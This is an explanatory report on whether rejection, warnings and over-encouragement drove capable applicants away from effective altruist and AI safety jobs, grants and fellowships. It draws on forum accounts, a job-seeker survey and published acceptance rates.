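# Discouraged applicants to effective altruist jobs, grants and AI safety programs: what the evidence shows

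## What does the claim about discouraged applicants say, and what would test it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from October 2026, traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries. Two financial professionals started GiveWell, which evaluates charities, in 2007. Two Oxford philosophers started Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income, in 2009. The movement's three main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Concern about AI grew alongside longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

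AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Many people in the field do not call themselves effective altruists, but it shares funders, career advisers and many staff with effective altruism. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had only about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

### Who hires, who pays and how people apply

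The employers are research nonprofits, university institutes, government bodies, grant-makers and the safety teams of AI companies. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which expects to give around $1 billion in 2026 for work on AI and biological risks combined. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. There are smaller funders, including one listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, but a person whom the largest funder turns down has few others of similar size to apply to.

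Many newcomers enter through fellowships. MATS pairs them with established researchers for ten weeks of mentorship and provides a $5,000 monthly stipend, housing and a computing budget. Anthropic, an AI company, has taken more than 200 people through its own fellowship since early 2025. People looking for ordinary jobs usually start with 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's main careers adviser. Its job board lists more than 3,000 new vacancies a year, according to its *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*.

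Applicants usually submit a form and a CV, then do a work test (a sample task done at home, sometimes for pay) and an interview. A few employers add a trial on the job. Muehlhauser, who sat on Open Philanthropy's hiring committee, gives the fullest description of one such round in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and twelve then did a three-month paid trial in person. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for their time on the tests and promised three months' severance to anyone who finished the trial without an offer. It hired four of the twelve, and a fifth person based on the work tests alone.

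Fellowship applications take less work, but still a substantial amount. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) includes one MATS applicant's own count of 22 hours: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test. The applicant also provided two references and did not receive an offer.

### Why applicants in 2018 and 2019 believed they were needed

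The message goes back to 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Over the next few years, 80,000 Hours and others described EA organisations as "talent-constrained", meaning held back more by a lack of suitable people than of money.

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 leaders, most of them at a gathering in Oakland that June. On a four-point scale of how much each shortage held their organisations back, talent scored 2.8 and funding 1.5. The leaders said the community's main bottleneck was turning moderately engaged people into dedicated ones. Most would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to get the right junior person three years earlier, and over a million for the right senior one. Open Philanthropy had declared hiring "a major priority for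 2018", according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, and it advertised its analyst jobs on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

A moderately engaged graduate could reasonably read all this as a personal invitation. The same survey also included reasons for caution further down. When leaders were asked to pick up to six kinds of talent that the community as a whole needed more of, government and policy experts got 23 votes, operations staff 21 and machine learning experts 19, while "people extremely enthusiastic about effective altruism" got none. 80,000 Hours also warned that many answers were probably gut reactions, and that people should not necessarily aim for the most highly valued jobs, because these called for rare combinations of skills.

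In November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to correct this impression in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, conceding that the confusion was "partly our fault". It explained that fields lack specific skills, and the more specific the skills, the fewer people have them, so a talent gap may mean that most people cannot easily help. It added that an organization that puts a high price on its last hire does not necessarily need another urgently, because a hiring round takes staff time and carries risk. The correction came late for people who had spent that year applying. In February 2019, one of them published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which described 20 applications and no offer and set off much of the later argument.

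Muehlhauser's review of the Open Philanthropy round explains how leaders could badly want more people and still reject so many applicants. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. But Open Philanthropy could not quickly tell which of them would do well, and it lacked the training material and well-defined work to give them. In most cases the committee could not judge a candidate's fit until about two months into the trial. At least in that round, the shortage was of places and supervisors.

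### The five links in the claim

The claim that grew out of these experiences is that selective hiring, together with warnings about doing harm by accident, drove capable people away from AI safety. It is really a chain of five statements:

1. Capable newcomers existed, who could have done useful work in AI safety.
2. Organisations rejected them, or somebody warned them to hold back.
3. They stopped trying.
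4. The rejection or the warning was the reason they stopped.
5. AI safety lost useful work as a result.

People who argue about the claim often establish one or two of these and take the others for granted. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), whose author has had a share of rejections, is a recent example. It says rejections can be extremely discouraging and can lead people to drop out of the field. It separates "near misses", good candidates whom a program lacked room for, from people who need more training or applied to the wrong track. Its evidence is a collection of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations, which is good evidence of what organisations tell people but cannot show what the recipients did next.

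Discouragement here means that a person stops applying, or never applies, because of a rejection, an expected rejection or a message. Someone who stops because they found a better job does not count. A rejected applicant is displaced if they move to other useful work, in which case the organisation loses them but the cause may not. For example, someone rejected from a fellowship who joins a government AI institute is displaced, while someone who returns to hospital medicine after a fifth rejection, still wanting to work on AI, is discouraged. The two look the same to the organisation that rejected them, because neither applies again.

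The distinction matters for the fifth statement. When a program rejects one good candidate and accepts another, someone still does the work. The loss to AI safety is whatever the rejected person would otherwise have done elsewhere in the field but didn't. If they do that work anyway, the loss is close to zero, however unpleasant the rejection was.

### Three possible causes

Selective hiring is the most visible possible cause of discouragement. It affects people who applied, it leaves records, and organisations could ease it by creating more places or training more managers.

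A downside-risk warning is advice that a well-meant project or career move may do harm, so newcomers should hold back or consult others first. People who follow such advice may never apply, so application records would not include them. Muehlhauser's figures suggest that strong candidates do hold back, whatever the reason. He thought that about a quarter of the 58 people who did best on his work tests, and three of the five hires, might not have applied without personal encouragement. He counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying otherwise, so the true number is probably lower. After its own hiring round, the Effective Altruism Foundation also called encouraging specific individuals crucial.

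The remaining possible explanation is the encouragement itself, since advisers may have promised, or seemed to promise, more places than there were. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum thread from February 2026, one commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after fifty customers. The tacos may be as good as advertised, but the other customers will not come back. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that well-qualified applicants often lack the context or particular skills a role requires, and that organisations cannot absorb many new people at once. The person who started the thread was not satisfied, and asked why funders do not pay for more managers and training if management is in short supply.

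Organizations continue to encourage people to work on AI safety. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety projects, with the line "You could solve one" about the field's unsolved problems. That November, 80,000 Hours ran a piece headed "Spend 2027 working on AI safety", although it had also told readers, when explaining its turn towards AI, that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

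People who blame over-encouragement should want fewer, or at least better-informed, applicants, while people who blame the warnings should want more. 80,000 Hours said in 2018 that it did not know whether to push for more applications or fewer, since it saw people fail to apply for jobs that would have suited them. The offer rate (offers divided by applications) does not settle the question. Selective hiring lowers it by cutting offers, and encouragement lowers it by adding applications. Warnings raise it by reducing applications, so a program's offer rate could rise even if it had frightened off half its best candidates.

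### What data would settle each link

Old application files could partly show whether capable newcomers existed. Work tests that assessors graded without seeing names are better evidence than résumés, but they are noisy too. A commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a 2025 forum post, pointed out that even an established exam such as the SAT cannot reliably pick the single best student from a good group, and doubted that a hiring round with a few subjective scores does better. If that is right, some applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff were as good as some who narrowly passed. What rejected applicants later achieved would be a stronger test. Researchers could easily count rejections from the same files, but not the people who read warnings, because nobody keeps a list of them.

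Finding out whether applicants stopped trying requires a survey that attempts to contact everyone who applied in a given year, wherever they now work. A survey sent through the movement's newsletters and forums will miss most of those who left.

Any other starting point introduces selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people observed differ from those who are not. Suppose that programs reject 1,000 people, of whom 100 (10%) give up out of discouragement and 900 carry on or find something better. A community survey reaches 40% of the 900, who are mostly still around, but only 5% of the 100. Of its 365 respondents, 5 gave up, or just over 1%. Now suppose that a forum thread asks for stories of rejection, and 20% of the discouraged reply but only 1% of the others do. That makes 20 replies from people who gave up and 9 from people who didn't, so 69% of the contributors gave up.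 Making either sample ten times larger would not bring its estimate any closer to 10% if the response rates stayed the same.

It is harder to show why people left the movement than to show that they left, because people leave for many reasons, including some the movement itself has given them. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes steady growth until 2022, then serious damage from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been the movement's best-known donor. An applicant who failed to get a job in the summer of 2022 and left that winter might have done so because of the rejection or the collapse, and might not be sure which.

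The usual approach to this problem is to compare applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it. If a program ranks its candidates and admits forty, numbers 38 and 43 are nearly the same when the decision is made, and luck largely decides which of them gets in. Researchers then follow both groups for some years and see who is still working in the field. A single cohort has only a handful of people near the cut-off, so the comparison needs several cohorts, and at MATS, where applicants apply to individual mentors, each mentor has a separate cut-off. A more serious problem is that the people admitted also get training, contacts and a stipend, any of which could keep them in the field. A gap between the groups would therefore show that admission matters, but not that rejection discourages people.

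Randomly varied messages can separate the two. A program could tell a randomly chosen half of its near misses that they came close, send the rest its standard letter, and count how many in each half apply again anywhere. Neither letter would need to say anything untrue. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that ML4Good, a training program, already has seven versions of its letter, and that the Lateral Workshop writes separately to its top rejected candidates. But these programs choose the letter according to the applicant, so the people who get the warmer one were stronger to begin with and would probably have applied again more often anyway. Warnings and encouragement could be tested the same way, by showing some visitors to a careers page the usual text and others a version with the caution or the number of applicants per place, then comparing how many in each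 group apply.

To test the final link, lost work, a study would need to know what the discouraged people do now, what they would have done otherwise, and how much the lost work was worth. It could find out the first but would have to guess at the other two, so it should report a wide range.

### The case that nothing unusual happened

A sceptic can believe the rejection stories and still doubt the claim, because AI safety is a popular field with few places, and popular fields turn most people away. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that an ordinary hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3% to 30%. Employers in other fields also complain of shortages while applicants struggle. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of recruiters found it harder to find qualified people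 at a time when 80% of job seekers felt unprepared to find a job.

In the replies to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, one commenter claimed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications for one job were nonsense or close to it, but gave no count to support this. A member of the 80,000 Hours staff noted that the job board then listed 715 vacancies. She estimated that five to ten thousand people consider themselves effective altruists, so the vacancies could not all be drawing hundreds of them. Her colleague who runs the board added that almost all high-impact jobs are outside EA organisations. On this view, most rejected people are displaced at worst, and many are better off.

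That may well be true, but it is a prediction about what happens to people after a rejection, so testing it requires the same follow-up data as testing the claim it opposes. The field's growth from 400 to 1,100 workers doesn't provide that data, because those figures include only the people who got in.

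## What have rejected applicants reported?

Rejected applicants have mostly told their stories on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. In February 2019, someone using the name "EA applicant" published one of these stories, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, and more than a hundred posts and comments have since linked to it.

### Twenty applications in twelve months

One EA applicant had studied medicine in Germany and wanted to work in longtermism, movement building, or "meta" activities such as grant-making. Fifteen of their 20 applications ended in rejection. One employer never replied, and another held an interview and then hired nobody. The applicant withdrew from the other three, once because of a visa problem and twice because they decided against a final work test or trial.

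Many of the jobs were with prominent people and organisations in the movement. They included chief of staff to William MacAskill and research assistant to Toby Ord, the two philosophers who started Giving What We Can. Three were at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, and three were at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford. EA applicant seems to have reached the final stage in five hiring processes. Employers who gave feedback at that point usually told them that they had met the standard but that another candidate was better.

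The post lists the hours spent on each application, from one to 50. They add up to about 298, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. Five applications account for 176 of them: a research programme at FHI (50), an Open Philanthropy grant for biosecurity researchers (40), two work trials (32 each) and the Open Philanthropy analyst job (22). The total includes only half of the travel time. It leaves out time spent finding vacancies and looking into visas, which EA applicant thought would roughly double it. Four of the 20 processes paid for some of the applicant's time.

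Applicants spent some of this time on tests without a time limit. Open Philanthropy told applicants that people had historically taken two to eight hours on one exercise, but set no maximum. EA applicant took 16 hours, and three acquaintances took 8, 16 and 24 hours. Muehlhauser, who managed that round, replied that leaving out a limit was an oversight and that he had now added one. The FHI programme asked for a research proposal, on which EA applicant spent 30 hours and four other applicants spent between one day and several weeks.

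Applicants who are narrowly rejected also spend much more time on the process than weak applicants do, because people who do well early on go through the longer tests. Charity Science, a charity that described its own hiring in the replies, estimated that half of its applicants left the process after about three hours and 85% after ten or fewer. EA applicant's 298 hours are therefore partly a sign of how good the applications were.

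One applicant had ranked 16th out of around 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They also wrote that they knew several people near the top of competitive courses who had applied for at least five positions in effective altruism and been rejected every time.

Few of the 20 positions were related to AI. One was a project manager's job with FHI's AI governance group. Another was chief operating officer of Ought, a nonprofit that worked on using AI to support human reasoning. A third employer, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, supports university research on extinction risks, including those from AI. None of the 20 was a technical AI research job, and at least three were in biosecurity, the field closest to the applicant's training. The post therefore provides little evidence about AI safety in particular.

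### A complaint about encouragement

EA applicant summed up how the job search felt in an imaginary speech by the movement. In it, the movement dismisses the applicant's old idea of working for Doctors without Borders, insists that it desperately needs people, and, 20 applications later, says "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". EA applicant added that nobody literally said this and that it was not accurate.

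In the replies they explained why they had kept applying. They had gone to several conferences, talked to dozens of people and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, and came away believing that the organisations were very short of talent and that getting a job would be easy. They had got far enough in a few application processes to feel encouraged. They also received emails about jobs at EA organisations, but 80,000 Hours never emailed them about a position in biosecurity.

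Personal invitations made this worse. EA applicant received several that seemed carefully written for them, and took each as a sign that they had a good chance. A friend who had received one described it as almost a job offer. Somebody also urged EA applicant to apply to be Open Philanthropy's chief operating officer, a job that went to the person who had run operations for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised, and that the hiring committee was now discussing the problem.

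EA applicant had not thought these jobs were clearly better than doing biosecurity work almost anywhere or taking a master's degree in machine learning. They had asked ten advisers to rank a list of options, and six put the Open Philanthropy job first. The advisers split almost evenly on whether the next best option was managing an EA organisation, biosecurity, or a machine learning degree leading to AI safety research. If this case harmed AI safety at all, it was probably because the promise of a job now made years of training look less attractive. EA applicant wrote that if they had known the odds, they would have applied for a few of these jobs and looked for options in biosecurity in the meantime.

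None of this is about warnings, and the closest thing in the discussion is a reply by another commenter, who invents a conversation in which a newcomer offers to research biosecurity and an insider answers, "Nah, you'd probably mess that up." He said he had dramatised it, and his main complaint was that the movement had become dismissive of donations. EA applicant wanted candidates to know how many others had applied and how long the process would take. That information would probably lead people to send fewer applications.

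### What other applicants replied

Several people who had applied for similar jobs in 2018 replied with their own figures. One had logged at least 220 hours on changing career that year, including about 101 on seven specific applications, which led to three offers, three rejections and one withdrawal. The offers were for a six-week internship at CEA, a place at the volunteer-run AI Safety Camp, and the FHI research programme that had rejected EA applicant after a 50-hour application. This commenter had spent 30 hours on theirs. Open Philanthropy had rejected both of them for the analyst job after the same test. Two people who spent similar hours per application could end the year with very different results, but their figures don't show whether luck or ability made the difference.

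The same commenter said they could afford the search because they had more than $10,000 in savings and parents they could move back in with. A trip to San Francisco for a conference and career advice cost between $1,000 and $5,000. They thought the movement "loses" more people in less comfortable positions than it otherwise would. Someone asked what "lose" meant, since a person who stops applying to EA organisations and takes another useful job might be a gain. The commenter agreed that such people might be a gain, but said that some of those who never apply would have been the best candidates.

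Another applicant reported a much better experience. Over about five months they applied for roughly ten roles, spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, and were paid $1,530 for that time. They also did a ten-day trial at CEA, which paid another $1,500, and took a job there after receiving two offers. They found none of the processes especially aggravating. After college, a hedge fund had put them through as many rounds without pay, and the news site Vox, the only employer outside the movement on their 2018 list, had asked for the most unpaid work. Someone else pointed out that scientists seeking professorships may send more than 50 applications and easily spend over 100 hours on them.

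A recent graduate of a leading university reported making over 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months. The search had worsened their depression and anxiety. They had begun to shed their identity as an effective altruist and felt "very disillusioned" about contributing to longtermist work. This reply comes closest to describing discouragement in the strict sense, but the writer did not say whether they had stopped applying. Another commenter, who described an ordinary background, had been severely depressed for a year and a half while trying to find effective altruist work. They then gave up trying to become a full professional and took contract work on the edge of the movement, where they felt useful and well supported.

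Muehlhauser also reported that some people had been put off before they applied. A colleague had heard some effective altruists say that perhaps they should not apply, because they would waste the organisations' time. Muehlhauser replied that applications did not waste Open Philanthropy's time, and a staff member at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, agreed. Unlike most of the thread, this is evidence that expecting rejection stopped someone from applying, but it is second-hand and gives no number.

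Several people with similar stories sent EA applicant private messages, and the post soon had 100 votes, when no earlier post seemed to have had more than 75. People may also have voted out of sympathy, or relief that somebody had raised the subject, and EA applicant did not personally know anyone else who had applied for quite so many jobs.

### Later accounts

*My mistakes on the path to impact*, published by a mathematics graduate in December 2020, is unusual in covering several years. The author applied for about seven research and grant-making roles in 2018 and reached the last stage four times. Open Philanthropy offered a three-month trial but could not provide a visa. The author then worked part-time as a research assistant before giving up on EA organisations and applying for ordinary graduate jobs. By then they had been unemployed or underemployed for more than two years and were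 crying every week. Their misery lifted almost immediately when they started as a data analyst in the British Civil Service in January 2020, and they were promoted that November.

The author blamed the idea that the movement was talent-constrained, which had led them to assume they would get a job at an EA organisation and to neglect their grades. They also blamed warnings about starting new projects, from which they had concluded that if their judgement was not good enough to start a project, it was not good enough for ordinary career decisions either. They thought 80,000 Hours had reasoned soundly on both subjects but the community had distorted its advice in passing it on. This is the only detailed account here that includes both encouragement and warnings. The warnings made the author defer to other people, who were recommending jobs at EA organisations, and did not stop the author from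 applying.

The case also shows how discouragement and displacement can overlap. Rejection led the author to lose hope and stop looking for EA jobs, and the author then found useful work in the Civil Service. Anyone who looked only at the author's employment in 2021 would see a contented civil servant and miss the two bad years.

Two shorter accounts show that small things can discourage or encourage an applicant. *Recovering from Rejection* is by someone who had "basically given up" on a high-impact career after two rejections from very selective organisations. They then answered an email from 80,000 Hours, which led them to meet people and hear about vacancies. They applied for seven or eight more jobs and joined CEA. They put this down to luck, since they delete a lot of emails. *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* is by someone who got an inflated idea of demand from reading about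 a talent gap in AI safety, and felt disillusioned by the sensible advice to get a PhD first. They got into the field fairly easily, through an internship at FHI and then two years as an engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

In *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), the pseudonymous Ávila described 18 rejections, 12 of them from within the movement. Most were from AI safety programs and internships, and two were for research grants. Most came in the first round, even though the programs were meant for people early in their careers. Ávila reported hearing from a representative of GovAI, an AI governance institute, that an opening was "so competitive it's probably not even worth applying". The speaker may have meant this kindly, but it could discourage a capable newcomer as much as a warning about doing harm.

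Ávila took full responsibility for the results but was puzzled by them. When one program's manager listed the usual reasons for an early rejection, such as no right to work in the United States or answers that looked written by ChatGPT, Ávila checked the application and could not find any of them. In June 2024, two months after publishing, Ávila reported about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

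*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, written by Siobhan Ball in 2025, complained more about the time spent on hiring than about disappointment. Ball had applied for roughly 25 roles since January, and most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants. She asked whether a months-long search was worth the staff time when adequate candidates were already known. She also mentioned a woman who had worked at a leading EA organisation for eight years and was now competing with newcomers. A man with three doctorates, who had co-founded the movement's Belgian branch, replied that he had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations in two years without success, and would probably become a high school teacher. Ball thought she would have to leave the movement's job market if nobody hired her soon.

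That autumn a recruiter at the charity incubator Ambitious Impact wrote in *Applying to EA orgs?* that they had spent more than 100 hours applying to 16 EA organisations before getting the job. They had already held four part-time roles in the movement and served on a board. *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?*, from September 2025, welcomes readers "to the club" and describes repeated rejection as the classic EA career path.

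More of these stories appeared in 2026, including *Celebrating the Dogged Search to Do Good* in April and *Why I won't wait for my dream EA role* in May, both of which link back to *After one year of applying for EA jobs*.

### What recurs and what has changed

Applicants still describe 15 to 30 attempts, hours spent on tests, and uninformative rejection letters. Being told that the movement needs people still makes rejection feel worse. An undated post, *EA Organizations Hiring Frustration*, also describes ignored emails and interviewers who arrived late. A commenter with hiring experience elsewhere thought that young managers often did not know any better.

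Recent applicants have been less surprised by the odds than earlier ones. In 2019 Muehlhauser wrote that jobs at the leading organisations had become much harder to get over the previous couple of years, and that many people, including himself to some extent, had not realised this until recently, possibly until that post. Applicants in 2024 and 2025 knew the odds or learned them as they went. Ball used the odds in her argument, and was annoyed that the encouragement had continued anyway.

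The jobs have changed too. EA applicant mostly wanted a permanent post at one of a handful of organisations that worked on the movement itself or on long-term risks in general, while Ávila mostly wanted a short placement in AI safety. Someone rejected from a placement loses a summer's work and perhaps a way into the field, but can try more such programs, and usually a later round. Some employers have also responded. Three years after EA applicant's post, one commented that they still regularly heard it mentioned in conversations about hiring and thought it had influenced many rounds. Ávila noted that payment for work tests was by then common, though another commenter estimated that between a quarter and a half of the EA hiring rounds they had entered still required two or three hours' work at the second stage.

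### Who writes these accounts, and when

The accounts are good evidence of how much time a search can take. Several writers broke their hours down by application and had little reason to invent them, although most of the figures are estimates. Several people describe depression that lasted for months or years. So much testimony makes it hard to doubt that hiring in this movement has harmed some people.

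These accounts are poor evidence of how many people had such an experience. Ávila published while waiting for other replies, because they might lose the motivation to write once they had a job. Applicants who eventually succeed likewise have less reason to describe their earlier rejections. Ball said that people in her position had told her privately that they felt misled but would not say so in public in case it hurt their chances. Ávila and EA applicant both wrote under pseudonyms for similar reasons.

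The accounts are equally weak evidence on whether people leave. Most of those whose later careers are known stayed close to the movement. EA applicant wrote of "moving on to other EA things", Ávila found places, *Recovering from Rejection* was written by someone who works at CEA, and the recruiter got a job in recruitment. In *Rejection thread stories and tips*, one contributor says an organisation rejected them and later made them an offer. None of these writers gave up for good on working in AI safety because of a rejection. Others may have, but people who leave for good rarely write on the EA Forum.

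### A survey of job seekers

*Thank You For Your Time* (Michaels, 2024) reports a survey that Julia Michaels ran without funding in August and September 2023 and published in July 2024. Michaels, a mid-career professional, had applied for 17 roles at EA organisations, and had been rejected from 15 and withdrawn from two. She advertised the survey in two EA Slack groups (one for Washington and one for people without a local group), on the Discord server of the career service Successif, and in 80,000 Hours' LinkedIn group.

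She received 91 responses. Nearly half came from people with less than ten years' experience, about a quarter from mid-career people, and most of the rest from recent graduates and students. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 75 (89%) expressed something negative, such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Ten expressed neutral feelings and five expressed positive ones, and a few people were in more than one group. Even if none of the seven who skipped the question had negative feelings, the negative share would be 82%.

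Michaels also asked what was keeping people from the right job, and counted how often each barrier came up.

| Barrier | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Needing to switch fields | 19 |
| Low confidence, imposter syndrome and similar problems | 15 |
| Competition for roles | 13 |
| Age, whether too young or too old | 11 |
| Difficulty finding roles that fit | 11 |
| Immigration rules, or perceived discrimination by country | 11 |
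| Unreasonable demands during hiring | 10 |
| Not knowing what employers want | 8 |
| Lack of a professional network | 7 |
| Too little time for the search | 5 |
| Salary needs | 4 |

Competition comes third, behind problems respondents saw in their own background or state of mind. Low confidence was mentioned 15 times, but it is unclear whether rejections caused it or it was there before the first application. Advice to hold back for fear of doing harm does not appear. This is only weak evidence that such advice mattered little to this group, since anyone who had followed it would probably not have been job hunting.

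Fifty-nine respondents agreed to a further conversation, and Michaels interviewed 19 of them for about 15 minutes each, stopping when she heard nothing new. The interviewees lived in Africa, Europe, North America, South America and Oceania. She could not include Asia because of the time difference. Their interests ranged from AI safety to animal welfare and climate change. They had been searching for between a month and three years, with an average of four months.

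A majority complained of a lack of transparency, and several used the words "black box" even for processes whose steps the employer had clearly published. Michaels took this to mean that applicants knew the order of the tests but not how employers made the decision. Many said the lack of useful feedback was their biggest barrier. After hours of tests, they could not tell whether to write better cover letters, meet more people or learn new skills. Some blamed a preference for elite Western candidates. One person without a reliable computer at home could apply only from work. When Michaels later compared her notes, she found that people who got a form letter or no reply tended to be somewhat hostile towards the employer, while people appreciated almost any personal feedback, even when it was not much use.

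Interviewees were also suspicious when a job reappeared after an apparently successful search, and one doubted that such jobs were real. Michaels, who has hired people herself, thought the usual reasons were overly specific requirements, a low salary or a new employee who had not worked out. A staff member of Animal Advocacy Careers, which advertises jobs in animal protection, reported in the replies to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact roles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the other roles. One would expect employers to readvertise a post when they struggle to fill it despite hundreds of applications, so doing so need not mean bad faith.

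Michaels collected no demographic data because she hoped to put respondents at ease. She later called this a mistake, since she could not say whether experiences differed by gender, ethnicity or nationality. She heard only from job seekers, not from employers or funders. Her respondents also chose to take part, and a survey about the difficulties of job hunting appeals most to people who are struggling to find work.

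Michaels also had no comparison group. Looking for work is unpleasant in most fields, as she acknowledged, and a survey of would-be academics or journalists might have produced a figure near 89% too. To find out whether EA job seekers are unusually unhappy, researchers would need to put the same question to people looking for work in other fields. The question covered the search as a whole, and Michaels does not report how many rejections each respondent had received, so her figures cannot show whether people felt worse after the tenth rejection than after the first.

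Everyone she reached was in a careers or community group in the late summer of 2023, and most were presumably still looking for a job. Like any survey sent through the movement's own channels, hers probably missed most people who had given up, which is its main limitation for studying who leaves. She also did not contact her 91 respondents again to find out what they did after being rejected.

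## How often are applicants rejected?

A few organisations have published figures from their own records, which include everyone who applied, not only those who chose to describe a rejection on a forum. Organisations that were hiring or admitting people mostly rejected well over 90% of applicants. Grant-makers rejected roughly 60% to 80%.

### Jobs

The most detailed hiring figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In 2022 it analysed 12 of the 34 roles in its recruitment system, covering January 2021 to April 2022. It left out most of the others because hiring was still under way or another team kept its own records. Seven of the 12 were "core" roles, such as product manager and events generalist, which CEA actively advertised. The other five were "expressions of interest" for jobs that CEA might fill later. Core roles drew an average of 54 applications each, and expressions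 of interest drew 53.

CEA invited 48% of the core applicants to a first stage, such as a trial task or a screening interview. It reported hiring 2.4% of those who applied, 4.7% of those who reached the first stage and 9.5% of those who reached the second.

A commenter calculated a lower rate of roughly 1.9%, based on CEA's seven hires from seven core roles with about 54 applications each. The 2.4% left out the one core role for which CEA hired nobody. That role seems to have been unusually popular, since seven hires at 2.4% imply about 290 applicants for the other six roles, leaving 80 or 90 for this one. CEA agreed that the lower figure was more useful. Applicants cannot know in advance whether a round will end in a hire, so the rate should include rounds without one. The commenter also wanted to count expressions of interest, which would lower the rate to 1.1%. CEA objected that it mainly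 used those lists to find candidates for later rounds, and wished it had left them out altogether.

Part of the confusion was about averaging, which CEA explained with an example. One role has 100 applicants and another has 10, and each ends in one hire. The chances of being hired are 1% and 10%, so the average over the two roles is 5.5%. But 110 people apply and two are hired, so the average applicant's chance is 1.8%. Both sides agreed that the second method is right. Averaging by role makes the average applicant's chance look three times as high as it is, because most people apply for the more competitive role.

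The CEA figures count a person who applied for three roles three times. They also count the few who withdrew along with those CEA rejected, and they don't count a candidate who ended up in a different team as a hire. CEA estimated that people who reached at least the first stage of a core role spent an average of 1.9 hours on the process, not counting the application form. EA applicant, whose story set off the debate in 2019, spent an average of about 15 hours on each application. Most of the applicants CEA rejected therefore spent little time on the process, and the few who got furthest spent the most.

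Less data is available from 80,000 Hours. A staff member wrote in the replies to *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that she had run five hiring rounds there, with 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants, or 557 in total. She did not say how many people she hired. The acceptance rate would be 0.9% with one hire per round and 1.8% with two. She thought, but wasn't sure, that the organisation's record was about 500 applicants, for a recent adviser round. A job at Open Philanthropy mentioned in the same discussion had more than 1,200.

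Muehlhauser gives numbers for the later stages of Open Philanthropy's 2018 analyst round but not the total number of applicants, which is needed to calculate an offer rate. Of the 58 people who did best on the work tests, the committee invited 17 to the trial, and the round ended with five hires. Even among those 58, about nine in ten did not get the job.

An employer's selection method also affects the rejection rate. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team*, its recruiters usually set a work test before any interview and generally pass only applicants who meet a standard fixed beforehand. They would rather lose a good candidate than hire someone without enough information. An employer with a fixed standard can reject hundreds of people and still have nobody to hire. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a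 grant-maker recalls being told, when offered the job, that no other candidates remained. The team has since tried to hire three or four more people for the same work and was far from sure it would find enough who met its standard.

### Grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants for longtermist work, in recent years mostly for work on AI risk. It approved 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), according to figures it published in *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). It rejected 153 of the applications at the outset, and excluding these it approved 159 of 672 (23.7%).

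The fund had accepted 37.4% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The acceptance rate halved within about a year. The implied share of applications that were desk-rejected also fell, from about a quarter to 19%, so a flood of hopeless applications does not explain the drop.

Money probably explains much of it. Zhang and colleagues write that the fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when funding for longtermist projects fell, and raised it several more times as its own cash ran short. The standard peaked around September 2023 and was back to its early 2023 level by the following spring. They told donors that projects just below the old standard would now narrowly pass. An applicant the fund narrowly rejected in September 2023 might have got the money six months later with the same proposal.

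These rates no longer apply to new applicants because the fund is shutting down. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that its managers are stepping back and that a new Transformative AI Fund, run by a different team, will cover much of the same ground. EA Funds, which hosts both, reports that the old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Where they had permission, the managers passed almost all open applications to Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders consider the same proposals. One refusal there may cover several funders, which makes it harder to compare with a refusal from a single fund.

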